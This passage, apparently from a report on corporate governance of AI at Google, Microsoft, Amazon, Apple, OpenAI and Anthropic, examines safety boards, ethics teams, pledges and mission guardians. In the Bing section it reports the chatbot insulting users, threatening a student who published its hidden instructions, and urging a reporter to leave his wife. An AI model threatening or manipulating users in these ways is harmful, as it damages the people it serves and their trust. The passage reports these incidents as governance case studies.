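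Dean left in August, the day Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become chairman. Turner praised Dean for honoring the 2018 pledge, but admitted that no public information connected the departure with the Pentagon. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, emphasizes other problems at the laboratory. If Turner was right that Google would listen only to a star who threatened to leave, the threat had to come before April 27.

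Employees in Britain are trying to build more lasting pressure through a union. In the spring, 98% of voting Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind backed a bid for recognition, according to union figures in Fortune (2026). They want Google to restore its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds (Morningstar, *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*). Google declined to recognize the union and its partner, Unite, but agreed to talks through a public mediator (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026).

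The talks did not satisfy the unions. On November 12 they asked a government committee to order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google says it has acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents. Steinhorn (2026) writes in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that about 1,200 London staff are expected to vote soon. The vote will measure support much better than the 98% figure, which came only from union members. The law has already helped organizers a little. A new right of access led Google to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, according to Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026).

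Even if the unions win recognition, Google will not have to negotiate over military contracts. British law requires an employer to bargain with a recognized union only over pay, hours and holiday, unless the employer agrees to more. A union would still give employees legal protection and a way to organize that Google can't shut down the way it can a mailing list.

### What the limits cost and what became of them

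Google's longer-lasting limits mostly applied to single products that it could give up without falling behind in its main business. Several of the estimates below of what Google gave up are rough, because it has never published this information.

| Limit | What keeping it cost | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| No further work on Project Maven (2018) | A few million dollars at first, and a share of a much larger program later | Google kept its word and Palantir took over |
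| No AI for weapons (2018) | Little at first; by 2026, military contracts and the risk of government retaliation | Google removed it in 2025, but a review still stopped one drone project |
| No surveillance that violates international norms (2018) | Possible sales to governments | Google removed it in 2025; the Pentagon agreement has only non-binding wording on domestic surveillance |
| DeepMind's pledge on lethal autonomous weapons (2018) | Possibly the Pentagon agreement | No public withdrawal; Turner argues that leaders who stayed are breaking it |
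| No general facial recognition service (2018) | Sales to customers who could go to Amazon | Lasted for years, with an exception for celebrities |
| Advice from an outside council (2019) | A public fight over its members | Google dissolved it after nine days |
| An internal team free to criticize Google's AI (until 2020) | Embarrassment over a valuable technology | Both leaders had gone by February 2021 |
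| No AI for one client's lending decisions (2020) | One client's project | Google turned the project down |
| No public chatbot until it met strict standards (until 2022) | The chance to release one before OpenAI | Google loosened its reviews within weeks of ChatGPT's release |
| No voice control for drone swarms (2026) | A chance at a $100 million contest | Google withdrew, officially for lack of resources |

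## What is the record at Microsoft, Amazon and Apple?

Microsoft once needed approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which it shared with OpenAI, before it could release a new frontier model. According to Microsoft, the two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review. The board reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that it had taken these steps well before any law required them.

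In late 2022, however, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes a 2026 New Yorker investigation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, but later confirmed that the test had included results from an early GPT-4 and that the board had approved it only afterward.

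OpenAI's directors did not hear about the test from their chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman also told them that the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4 when it had approved only one. Both episodes added to the distrust behind OpenAI's crisis in 2023.

The test was small, and there is no public evidence that it seriously hurt anyone. But it shows a weakness in the board's authority. Microsoft had the model and the servers, so the Bing team could start a test without asking the board. The companies could have set up the servers so that they would not run a new model for the public until the board approved it. They could also have punished whoever skipped the review, but neither company has announced any penalty.

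### The Bing chatbot

Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to a limited group of users on February 7, 2023. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said of Google that day, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Microsoft had a strong commercial reason to hurry, because Bing had a tiny share of the search market and the company told investors that each percentage point it gained in the search advertising market was worth $2 billion a year in revenue.

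That June, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing the chatbot so soon without more training. Within days of the launch, the chatbot insulted users and threatened a student who had published its hidden instructions. On February 16, The New York Times printed a conversation in which the chatbot told a reporter it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The next day, Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day, because the chatbot behaved worst in long conversations. The company began relaxing the limits within a week.

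The limit was a sensible fix, and starting with a limited group meant that fewer people saw the failures. But Microsoft had already seen an earlier version misbehave in India. The embarrassment did Microsoft little harm, since people joined the waiting list in huge numbers and investors were more worried about Google. Microsoft had little to lose in search, while a chatbot that made things up could damage Google's main business. This fits the argument that a company with a profitable position to protect can be more cautious, although Google soon followed Microsoft's hasty example.

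### Microsoft's ethics team

In March 2023, a month after the launch, Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team as part of 10,000 layoffs across the company. The team's job was to help product designers apply Microsoft's AI principles. The newsletter Platformer reported that the team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganization in October 2022. In a recording of a meeting about that reorganization, a vice president, John Montgomery, told the team that Nadella and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were putting great pressure on staff to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly.

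The team had earlier warned that an image generator in Bing could hurt artists by copying their styles. Platformer reported that Microsoft tested the product without adopting the team's proposed remedies. Microsoft said it had made changes to address the concerns.

Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI, which writes company rules and reviews sensitive cases. In May 2023 it said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, more than a third of them full time. Ethics work therefore continued after Microsoft cut seven people, but the company lost specialists who worked directly with designers while it was adding OpenAI's models to many of its products. Headcount is a poor measure of that loss, because someone who can alter a design before launch may matter more than several who write guidelines.

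### Limits on reading faces

Microsoft has kept stricter limits on software that analyzes faces. In June 2020, a day after Amazon paused police use of its system, Microsoft promised not to sell facial recognition to American police until a federal law regulated it (Gadgets 360 (2021)). The promise did not mention federal agencies. Emails that the American Civil Liberties Union obtained showed Microsoft had earlier tried to interest the Drug Enforcement Administration in the technology.

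In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire features that guessed people's emotions, age and gender from their faces. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, explained that experts did not agree on what emotions are or whether software could infer them from a face. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had a year to stop using them. Microsoft also began requiring customers to apply before they could use its software to identify people. It kept some of the retired features for Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people.

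Microsoft's removal of emotion recognition features is its best example of restraint by internal governance. The decision followed a long review of the company's rules for responsible AI. Academics had criticized emotion recognition for years, but no scandal that month forced Microsoft to act. Removing the features also cost little, because they were a minor part of a huge cloud business, and it spared Microsoft complaints about products that might not have worked. Delaying Bing, by contrast, might have meant giving up a chance at billions in search revenue.

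### Can Microsoft repair its security culture?

The record on computer security is longer. In May 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the Microsoft-hosted email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, investigated the attack. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that Microsoft could have prevented it and that the company's security culture was "inadequate".

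The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Anyone with such a key can forge passes that email servers accept. Microsoft should have retired this one in March 2021. It used to replace keys by hand, but it stopped replacing them entirely that year after a replacement caused a large cloud outage, and it never finished an automatic system. A second flaw let a key meant for consumer accounts also open government and business email. Replacing keys every month, as the review board suggested, would have made a stolen key useless within weeks.

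State Department staff, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, using an alert they had built from detailed access logs. Microsoft offered those logs only to customers with a more expensive license, so victims without it could not have used the same method. In July 2023, Microsoft agreed to make more logs available at no extra charge. SecurityWeek describes a wider conflict of interest, in which Microsoft used its own security problems to sell customers more security products.

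The company also explained the theft badly. In September 2023 it wrote that the hackers had probably obtained the key from a file saved after a software crash. It soon realized that it had no evidence the file contained the key, but it took six months to correct the statement, and did so only after repeated questions from the investigators. Microsoft told them it considered the errors "not material". In the meantime, customers believed that Microsoft knew how the hackers got in and had fixed the problem.

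In theory, market discipline should work better on Microsoft's security than on most AI risks. The victims were Microsoft's own customers, some of them very powerful, and competitors had stronger protection because Google and Amazon had redesigned their systems after earlier attacks. But a government department can't easily move its email, documents and passwords to another supplier, so Microsoft could neglect its customers' security without losing many of them.

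### The pledge and executives' pay

In its report of April 2, 2024, the review board asked Nadella and Microsoft's directors to publish a timetable for reform, and suggested putting new features on hold until security had improved substantially. Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman and chief software architect, had given a similar order in 2002, and the review board concluded that the company had drifted away from it.

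On May 3, 2024, Microsoft promised to put security above everything else. Nadella told employees to "do security" whenever they had to choose between it and another priority. The company expanded its Secure Future Initiative, a reform program it had started the previous November, and later made security part of every employee's performance review.

Microsoft also tied senior executives' pay to the program. Brad Smith, the company's president, told Congress in June that one-third of the individual performance part of their annual bonuses would depend on security. Nadella asked the directors to consider the failures when setting his bonus for the year to June 2024. They gave him $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million.

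This is an unusually direct way to make an executive bear the cost of a safety failure, but it was a small part of Nadella's pay. His total for the year still rose 63% to $79.1 million, mostly in shares. The rule for later years was weaker still. Even if individual performance had determined the whole of a $10.7 million bonus, the security part would have been a third of it, or about $3.6 million. For pay of $79.1 million, the most that security could affect was therefore

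3.6 / 79.1 ≈ 4.5%.

A chief executive who neglected security to raise the share price by 5% might easily gain more from their shares than they lost in bonus. The directors also judge the executives' performance, so the incentive is weaker if they are reluctant to report a failure. Someone as rich as Nadella may care more about the public embarrassment of a smaller bonus than about the money.

### Did security improve?

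Microsoft fixed much of what had gone wrong in 2023. It moved its signing keys into better-protected systems that replace the keys automatically. Microsoft said that by April 2025 the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers had worked on its security program. Of the program's 28 objectives, it had nearly completed five and made significant progress on 11. This is serious effort, but the figures come from Microsoft and mostly measure work done rather than attacks prevented.

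Recall was an early test of Microsoft's pledge to put security first. The AI feature takes frequent pictures of a computer's screen so that the user can search them later. Microsoft announced it on May 20, 2024, seventeen days after making the pledge. Researchers quickly found that malicious software could read its unprotected database, which might contain anything the user had viewed. Microsoft turned the feature off by default, added encryption and then postponed the launch. Recall did not reach most eligible computers until April 2025. Microsoft eventually delayed a major feature for the sake of security, but its internal review had failed to stop a product with an obvious security problem.

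In July 2025 hackers exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft had released a fix earlier that month that did not fully work. Researchers counted about 400 affected organizations, and Bloomberg reported that they included the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. ProPublica also reported that month that engineers in China had been helping maintain Defense Department systems, supervised by Americans who often lacked the skills to check their work. Microsoft stopped the practice within days.

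A company with as many products as Microsoft will suffer some successful attacks however careful it is, so the SharePoint attack alone does not show that the reform failed. The arrangement with Chinese engineers is more troubling because it was a long-standing choice that managers could have reviewed without any new technology. Microsoft has gotten better at fixing known weaknesses, but journalists and hackers were still finding risks that its own review should have caught.

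Microsoft also lost its most effective outside examiner in January 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board. The review board had questioned 20 organizations, compared Microsoft with its competitors and made the company correct a false statement. Microsoft's directors can do some of this work, but they were already overseeing the company when it stopped replacing its keys.

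### An Israeli military unit

A newspaper investigation led Microsoft to cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025. In August The Guardian and its partners reported that the unit, Unit 8200, had used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. In May, after an earlier review, the company had said it had found no evidence that its technology was used to harm people in Gaza, though it admitted it could not see everything customers did.

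Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate the new report. On September 25 Smith told employees that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft had checked its own business records, including accounts and internal messages, without reading the customer's files. It continued to provide cybersecurity and other services to Israel.

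Employees had protested for more than a year, and Microsoft had fired several of them, including some who occupied Smith's office that August. Their campaign kept attention on the contracts, but the company acted only after journalists supplied specific facts. Without its terms of service, Microsoft would also have had no clear rule to enforce. Smith thanked The Guardian for its reporting, which included information from people inside the military that Microsoft could not have obtained from its own records.

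The immediate benefit to Palestinians may have been small. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's data center in the Netherlands soon after the investigation appeared, and that intelligence sources expected the data to go to Amazon. If so, Microsoft stopped taking part without ending the surveillance. Its decision may still have made such work more difficult and expensive for the customer, which had to move an enormous amount of data in a hurry.

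### Amazon's pause on police face matching

On June 10, 2020, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition service. George Floyd's murder by a Minneapolis police officer 16 days earlier had set off nationwide protests. IBM had left the facial recognition business two days before Amazon's announcement, and civil rights groups and some of Amazon's investors had long wanted the company to stop selling Rekognition to police, according to Fortune (2020). In a 2018 ACLU test, the service wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mug shots. Amazon argued that the ACLU had accepted matches at too low a confidence level.

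Before the protests, Amazon defended these sales, and neither its managers nor its shareholders were moving toward a ban. Andy Jassy, then head of its cloud business, AWS, and now Amazon's CEO, told employees in 2018 that he felt positive about the value the service gave customers, including police (Khalili, in *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech*). In 2019, a shareholder proposal to stop sales to governments won only 2.4% of the vote. In early 2020, AWS was still writing rules for police customers.

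The pause cost Amazon very little existing revenue, though the company may have hoped for larger contracts later. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of Amazon's best-known police customers, paid about $700 to load its photographs and then about $7 a month. Even 10,000 customers paying that monthly fee would have brought in less than $1 million a year.

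Amazon said the pause would give Congress time to pass a law. Congress had not passed one by May 2021, when the company extended the pause indefinitely. The ACLU (2021) responded that the dangers of police use were the same as a year earlier. The pause was still in Amazon's service terms in 2026, so it has lasted much longer than the company first promised.

### What the pause leaves out

The original announcement covered "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology", but the service terms are narrower. AWS bans police departments from using the face comparison feature in criminal investigations but lets them use it to look for missing people. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* found that the ban's limit to criminal investigations first appeared in archived copies of the terms from June 26, 2020, about two weeks after the announcement.

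The terms also contain separate rules for "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations. These agencies must train their staff, tell the public that they use it and have a person check a match before acting on it. The broader phrase suggests that an agency such as the FBI may not count as a police department, and so may be allowed to use face comparison in ways that a city's police may not.

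In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition in a project to search images and videos for nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information". Rekognition has many features that do not involve faces, so the disclosure does not prove that the FBI was using it to match faces. Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the pause covered the FBI and whether Amazon had blocked the FBI's access to facial recognition. Amazon answered neither question, replying only that nothing in the disclosure showed a violation. The FBI declined to comment.

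A former employee, Charles Forrest, has claimed in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to British police despite the pause, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. Amazon says it kept its promise worldwide. In 2025, Biometric Update reported from internal police emails that AWS also promotes other companies' surveillance products to American police, including a face-tracking tool from Veritone. This does not break the promise about Rekognition, but it lets Amazon earn money from similar police work through its cloud.

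In November 2026 The Guardian reported that the Israeli military, which is also not a police department, had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's servers early in the Gaza war to use Rekognition. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* summarizes the investigation, which relied on leaked documents and military sources. The military reportedly used the service to look for both hostages and suspected militants. A group of Amazon workers then started a petition demanding that the company stop selling facial recognition technology to Israel (Saunders 2026, *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition*).

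AWS told The Guardian that it had no "visibility" into what customers ran in its cloud. Microsoft also lacked visibility into Unit 8200's use of its cloud, but found useful evidence in its own business records. Amazon could check similar records, especially if the military notified it of the upload, as The Guardian reported. But Amazon might be less free than Microsoft to act on what it found. In 2025 The Guardian reported that Amazon and Google, in their joint cloud contract with Israel, had agreed not to cut off government users even for breaking the companies' terms.

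### Amazon's safety framework without most of its models

Amazon's framework for severe risks covers only the company's own AI models. Amazon is winding down most of those models to concentrate on frontier models, so for now the framework applies to a smaller part of the AI that its customers use.

A new frontier model would test the framework much harder than Amazon's earlier models did. Amazon judged Nova Premier safe to release, so executives did not have to choose between launching a dangerous model and holding it back. If a future model matched its competitors but crossed the cyber threshold, Amazon would have to consider delaying it after spending heavily to catch up, while other companies were already selling models with similar abilities.

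Most customers will still rent other developers' models through Amazon's Bedrock service. Amazon could require each developer to publish a severe-risk assessment before Bedrock offers its model. The requirement would have little effect on models whose weights are freely available, because customers could download them and run them on rented servers. But it would give developers who want access to Amazon's business customers a reason to test their models. Amazon would also lose some sales, since customers who could not find a model on Bedrock might get it from Microsoft or Google.

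### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021, Apple announced a safety measure that many safety and privacy experts considered dangerous. Under the plan, iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, Apple's online storage service. The phone would turn each photo into a short code, called a hash, and compare the hash with those of images known to child protection organizations. Apple would learn of possible matches only when an account had about 30 of them. An employee would then check the images before Apple reported the account.

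The high threshold made accidental accusations very unlikely. Suppose that one innocent photo in a million produces a false match, which was the cautious rate that Apple assumed. A person with n photos should then have λ = n/1,000,000 false matches on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least 30 is approximately

λ³⁰ / 30!

when λ is small. With 100,000 photos, λ is 0.1 and the chance is far below one in a trillion, Apple's stated limit. Independence is a generous assumption, because someone may take 30 nearly identical pictures of the same scene. Within two weeks researchers had also made different images produce the same hash deliberately, though Apple said its servers would run a second check.

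Critics worried more about governments, which could order Apple to add political images to the database. The phone would search for them in the same way. Apple promised to refuse, but more than 90 civil society groups asked it to drop the plan. Reuters reported that Apple employees raised similar concerns in internal messages. Twenty-nine days after the announcement, on September 3, Apple postponed the scanning. It abandoned the plan in December 2022, when it also offered users stronger encryption for their stored photos.

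This was neither a clear success nor a clear failure of internal governance. Apple listened to technical criticism before it turned on a system that might have been difficult to control, but it had announced the plan without finding out how strongly privacy experts would object. Dropping the plan also suited Apple, which sells phones partly on their privacy, while much of the harm fell on abused children, who had no say as customers. In 2023 Apple made 267 reports of suspected abuse material to the main American clearing house, compared with about 1.5 million from Google. Victims sued Apple in 2024 over its decision not to scan.

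Apple did keep a less intrusive measure from the same announcement, a warning shown to children when they receive or try to send nude pictures in Messages. The phone analyzes the pictures itself and does not notify Apple. The feature costs Apple little and fits its business, and the company later extended it to more apps and countries.

### Apple's false headlines

In December 2024 Apple's AI combined several BBC news alerts on an iPhone into a summary that falsely claimed Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. The summary appeared under the BBC's name, so readers could blame the broadcaster for an error by Apple's software.

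The BBC complained publicly on December 13. More false summaries followed, including one that named a darts player as the winner of a final not yet played. Apple first promised to label the summaries more clearly. On January 16, 2025, it said it would suspend the summaries for news and entertainment apps while it improved the feature. It brought them back later that year as an option, with a warning that they might be wrong.

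Apple had tested the feature and called it a beta version, but publishers could not remove their own alerts from it. Suspending it did Apple little harm, since few people buy a phone for its news summaries. Yet Apple took five weeks to do so, and acted only after pressure from a famous broadcaster. A small local newspaper with the same complaint might have waited longer.

Apple was more cautious with a product that could embarrass it directly. In March 2025 it delayed an improved version of its assistant, Siri, that could use personal information and act inside apps. Bloomberg reported that the new features worked only about two-thirds of the time. Apple had already advertised them to sell phones, so the delay led to lawsuits and a change of management. Apple accepted these serious consequences to avoid angering its customers with a faulty assistant, so in this case market discipline favored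 safety.

### Who answers for a borrowed model?

Apple increasingly depends on other companies' AI. Since December 2024, Siri has been able to pass questions to ChatGPT with the user's permission. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Gemini. Bloomberg had reported that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year for the technology, much less than Google spends on developing AI.

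Apple's use of Gemini divides responsibility for safety between Apple and Google. Google tests Gemini for severe risks and decides whether the original model is fit to release. Apple adapts it, chooses what it may do on a phone, and runs it on Apple devices and servers. If the assistant sends a private message to the wrong person, Apple is the obvious company to blame. But if it helps someone plan a cyberattack, the cause might be a dangerous ability that Google missed, a safeguard that Apple weakened, or both.

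Apple's privacy protections make it harder to tell who is responsible. Apple designed its AI servers so that its own staff can't read users' requests. Google can't monitor users there either, although it relies on such monitoring as one of the safeguards for its most capable models. The privacy that protects ordinary users may therefore also hide someone who repeatedly seeks help with an attack. Apple could run automatic checks inside the protected system, but it has not published a framework that explains what it would test for or when it would refuse a model from Google. A private contract between the companies may settle some of this, but it would not show outsiders whom to hold responsible.

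### What made the companies act?

The three companies usually acted soon after someone outside the company drew attention to a problem. The table shows the number of days between the event that put the most pressure on the company and the company's announcement.

| What the company did | What it gave up | What came before | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft limited Bing conversations (2023) | Some use of a new product | A disturbing conversation in The New York Times | 1 |
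| Microsoft retired emotion recognition (2022) | A minor cloud feature | Years of academic criticism and an internal review | No single event |
| Microsoft put security first (2024) | A large amount of engineering time | A government report | 31 |
| Microsoft cut off services to Unit 8200 (2025) | Part of one customer's business | An investigation by The Guardian | 50 |
| Amazon paused police face matching (2020) | Very small sales | George Floyd's murder | 16 |
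| Apple postponed photo scanning (2021) | A child protection measure | Its own announcement of the plan | 29 |
| Apple suspended news summaries (2025) | A minor phone feature | A complaint from the BBC | 34 |

Internal rules still influenced what the companies did under pressure. Microsoft could cut off Unit 8200 because its terms prohibited mass surveillance and its contract apparently let it enforce them. Microsoft took 50 days to respond, whereas the report about Amazon's Rekognition was only 19 days old on December 5, 2026. But Amazon has responded poorly so far by claiming that it cannot see what customers do.

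Public cases may make internal governance look weaker than it is, because journalists rarely hear about products that reviewers stopped. Microsoft says that employees had submitted more than 900 sensitive uses of AI for review by the end of 2023. Smith has described refusing to supply facial recognition to a California police agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers stopped. In 2024 Microsoft's researchers decided not to release VASA-1, a system that turns one photograph and a voice recording into a realistic video of someone talking. But the company has not published how many of the sensitive uses it refused, or how much revenue it gave up.

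All three companies showed restraint largely because they gave up little by it. Amazon could give up $7 a month from a sheriff's office more easily than a large government cloud contract. Apple's decision not to scan photos strengthened its reputation for privacy. Microsoft's security program is the main exception, because it used thousands of engineers who could have built new products. The program followed a public investigation by people with access to the company, who compared it with its competitors and identified the decisions that had gone wrong. Microsoft also had to protect government customers, which had leverage because they buy a great deal of its software. People who might be harmed by a dangerous AI model but buy nothing from its developer have no comparable leverage.

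## Would a different legal structure restrain profit-seeking better?

Only shareholders can vote in an ordinary corporation, however much its AI might harm other people. A few AI laboratories have tried to protect outsiders by giving power to people who don't answer to investors. Fried and Reiter (2026) call these people "mission guardians" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. One of the earliest attempts took place inside Google.

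### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London laboratory, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis later said publicly that Google had agreed, as conditions of the sale, not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and to set up an ethics board. Neither company published the contract or named the board's members.

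The New York Times reported that the ethics board met once, in 2015, at Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Musk took part, and a few months later he helped found OpenAI. In 2019 the magazine 1843 described a stronger agreement that would put the board in control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built.

DeepMind's leaders also spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. According to The Wall Street Journal, they wanted one like those used by non-profit groups, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks in 2021. A council of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

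DeepMind's published accounts help explain why it lost. It made a loss of £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. DeepMind had the most bargaining power before the sale, when it could still have turned Google down. After the sale, it was asking its only source of money to give up control voluntarily. Google now supplies Gemini, which DeepMind builds, to the Pentagon, and without seeing the 2014 contract, outsiders can't tell whether this breaks the condition on military use.

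### OpenAI's board against its staff and Microsoft

OpenAI began as a non-profit, partly so that its founders could develop AI without a duty to maximize profit. Donations did not cover the cost, so it created for-profit subsidiaries that could sell shares to investors and employees. Investors agreed to cap their returns at up to 100 times what they put in. The non-profit's board kept control of everything and owed its duties to the mission.

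On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Within days, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and every OpenAI employee. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had fired him left.

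Microsoft's job offer made the employees' threat credible, because they could resign without giving up their work or their income. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its access to servers, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. The board had the legal right to choose a chief executive, but it could not run the company if Microsoft hired away the employees or cut off the servers.

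In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors. An agreement with California's attorney general also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). No reviewer at Google, Microsoft or Amazon is known to have as strong a formal power.

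In practice, Altman or somebody he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to step in to stop a release. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where, as the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker, it is hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The two exceptions are the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who sits only on the foundation's board, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board without a vote. The agreement could also change. Fried told Fortune (2026) that if the structure got in the way of a stock market listing, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement.

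### Staff and partners with a share of the profits

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their missions against the wrong people. The original theory of amoral drift concerns shareholders and takeover bidders. Both companies had limited their shareholders' power but had given large stakes to employees and technology companies, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can sell, but engineers who leave or a supplier that turns off the servers may cause the company to collapse.

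Owning shares also changes which risks an employee wants the company to take. Suppose a careful plan would certainly make a company worth $100 billion, while a hasty plan has a 60% chance of making it worth $200 billion and a 40% chance of ruining it. An employee who receives only a salary prefers the careful plan because it keeps the job safe. For an employee with 0.1% of the shares, the hasty plan is worth $120 million on average and the careful one $100 million, though neither figure includes harm to outsiders.

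OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake in 2023. They were preparing to sell shares when the crisis began. Outside investors started to withdraw from the sale, and some considered valuing their stakes at zero. The sale went ahead in February 2024 and valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

But the same employees might have threatened to leave for other reasons. They may have liked Altman or distrusted a board that explained very little, and the chapter acknowledges that its account is speculative. Employees who own shares also don't always favor profit. Thousands of Google employees, many of them paid partly in stock, opposed Project Maven. But that protest put only one small contract at risk, while the OpenAI board's decision threatened to make everyone's shares worthless. The theory is most convincing when restraint endangers the whole company, which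 is also when guardians would matter most.

The chapter discusses paying employees extra shares if the company meets safety goals over about three years. Whoever measured safety would come under pressure from everyone whose pay depended on the result, and some dangers might appear only after the shares had been paid out. Another idea is a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the company abandons its mission, diluting the existing owners. The company could use such loans to pay its suppliers in cash instead of stock. It would be difficult to find lenders willing to accept a low return for the sake of a mission in an industry that needs hundreds of billions of dollars.

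### When guardians do too much

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may give in to commercial pressure. They add that guardians may do too much, because nobody can remove them and they have no incentive to produce good results. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, which the consumer goods company Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed that independent directors, who would choose their own successors, could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission.

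Disagreements stayed private for about twenty years. In July 2021 the independent directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor got involved, and the directors and Unilever went to court. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors had harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted, a combination that Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Unilever separated from its ice cream business in 2025.

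They see the same pattern at OpenAI. The board fired Altman, which nearly destroyed the value of the investors' stakes, and then board members lost their seats. Some of the researchers most concerned about safety eventually left to found competing companies, so OpenAI may have become less safe.

Two cases are not many, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge, and both are messier than this account suggests. Unilever's shares also suffered in January 2022 from its failed £50 billion attempt to buy a consumer health business, so the ice cream dispute doesn't explain all of its losses. At OpenAI, an independent review concluded that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. If so, the directors were not sacrificing profit for the mission in the way the theory assumes. The researchers who left may also have made other companies safer. (Fried has been an expert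 witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, which discloses this.)

The best defense of guardians is that their successes are hard to see. A chief executive who expects an objection may drop a reckless plan before anybody hears of it. Ben & Jerry's directors had their powers for two decades before the crisis, and they may have won some of the private disputes in that time. Investors' losses also matter less when the question is whether a structure protects the public. Fried and Reiter agree that guardians who cost investors money but advance the mission are doing their job.

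OpenAI's crisis fits both theories because its board had great legal power but very little practical power. It could fire the chief executive in an afternoon, but it had no second supplier of computing, no successor the staff would accept and no public explanation ready. A board in that position may do nothing for years and then do something disastrous. More legal authority would not have helped the board much, but cash reserves and a supplier that had promised to stay out of the dispute might have.

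### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust guard that purpose and have no financial interest in the company. They serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. At the time of the listing, one of the five seats was vacant and the others were held by a global health executive, a national security expert, a physicist and a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

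The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The other three are chosen in a general vote, in which the seven co-founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes and public shareholders split the rest. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the founders lose this share only after the company that holds it has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave each with about $4 billion and a considerable interest in the share price.

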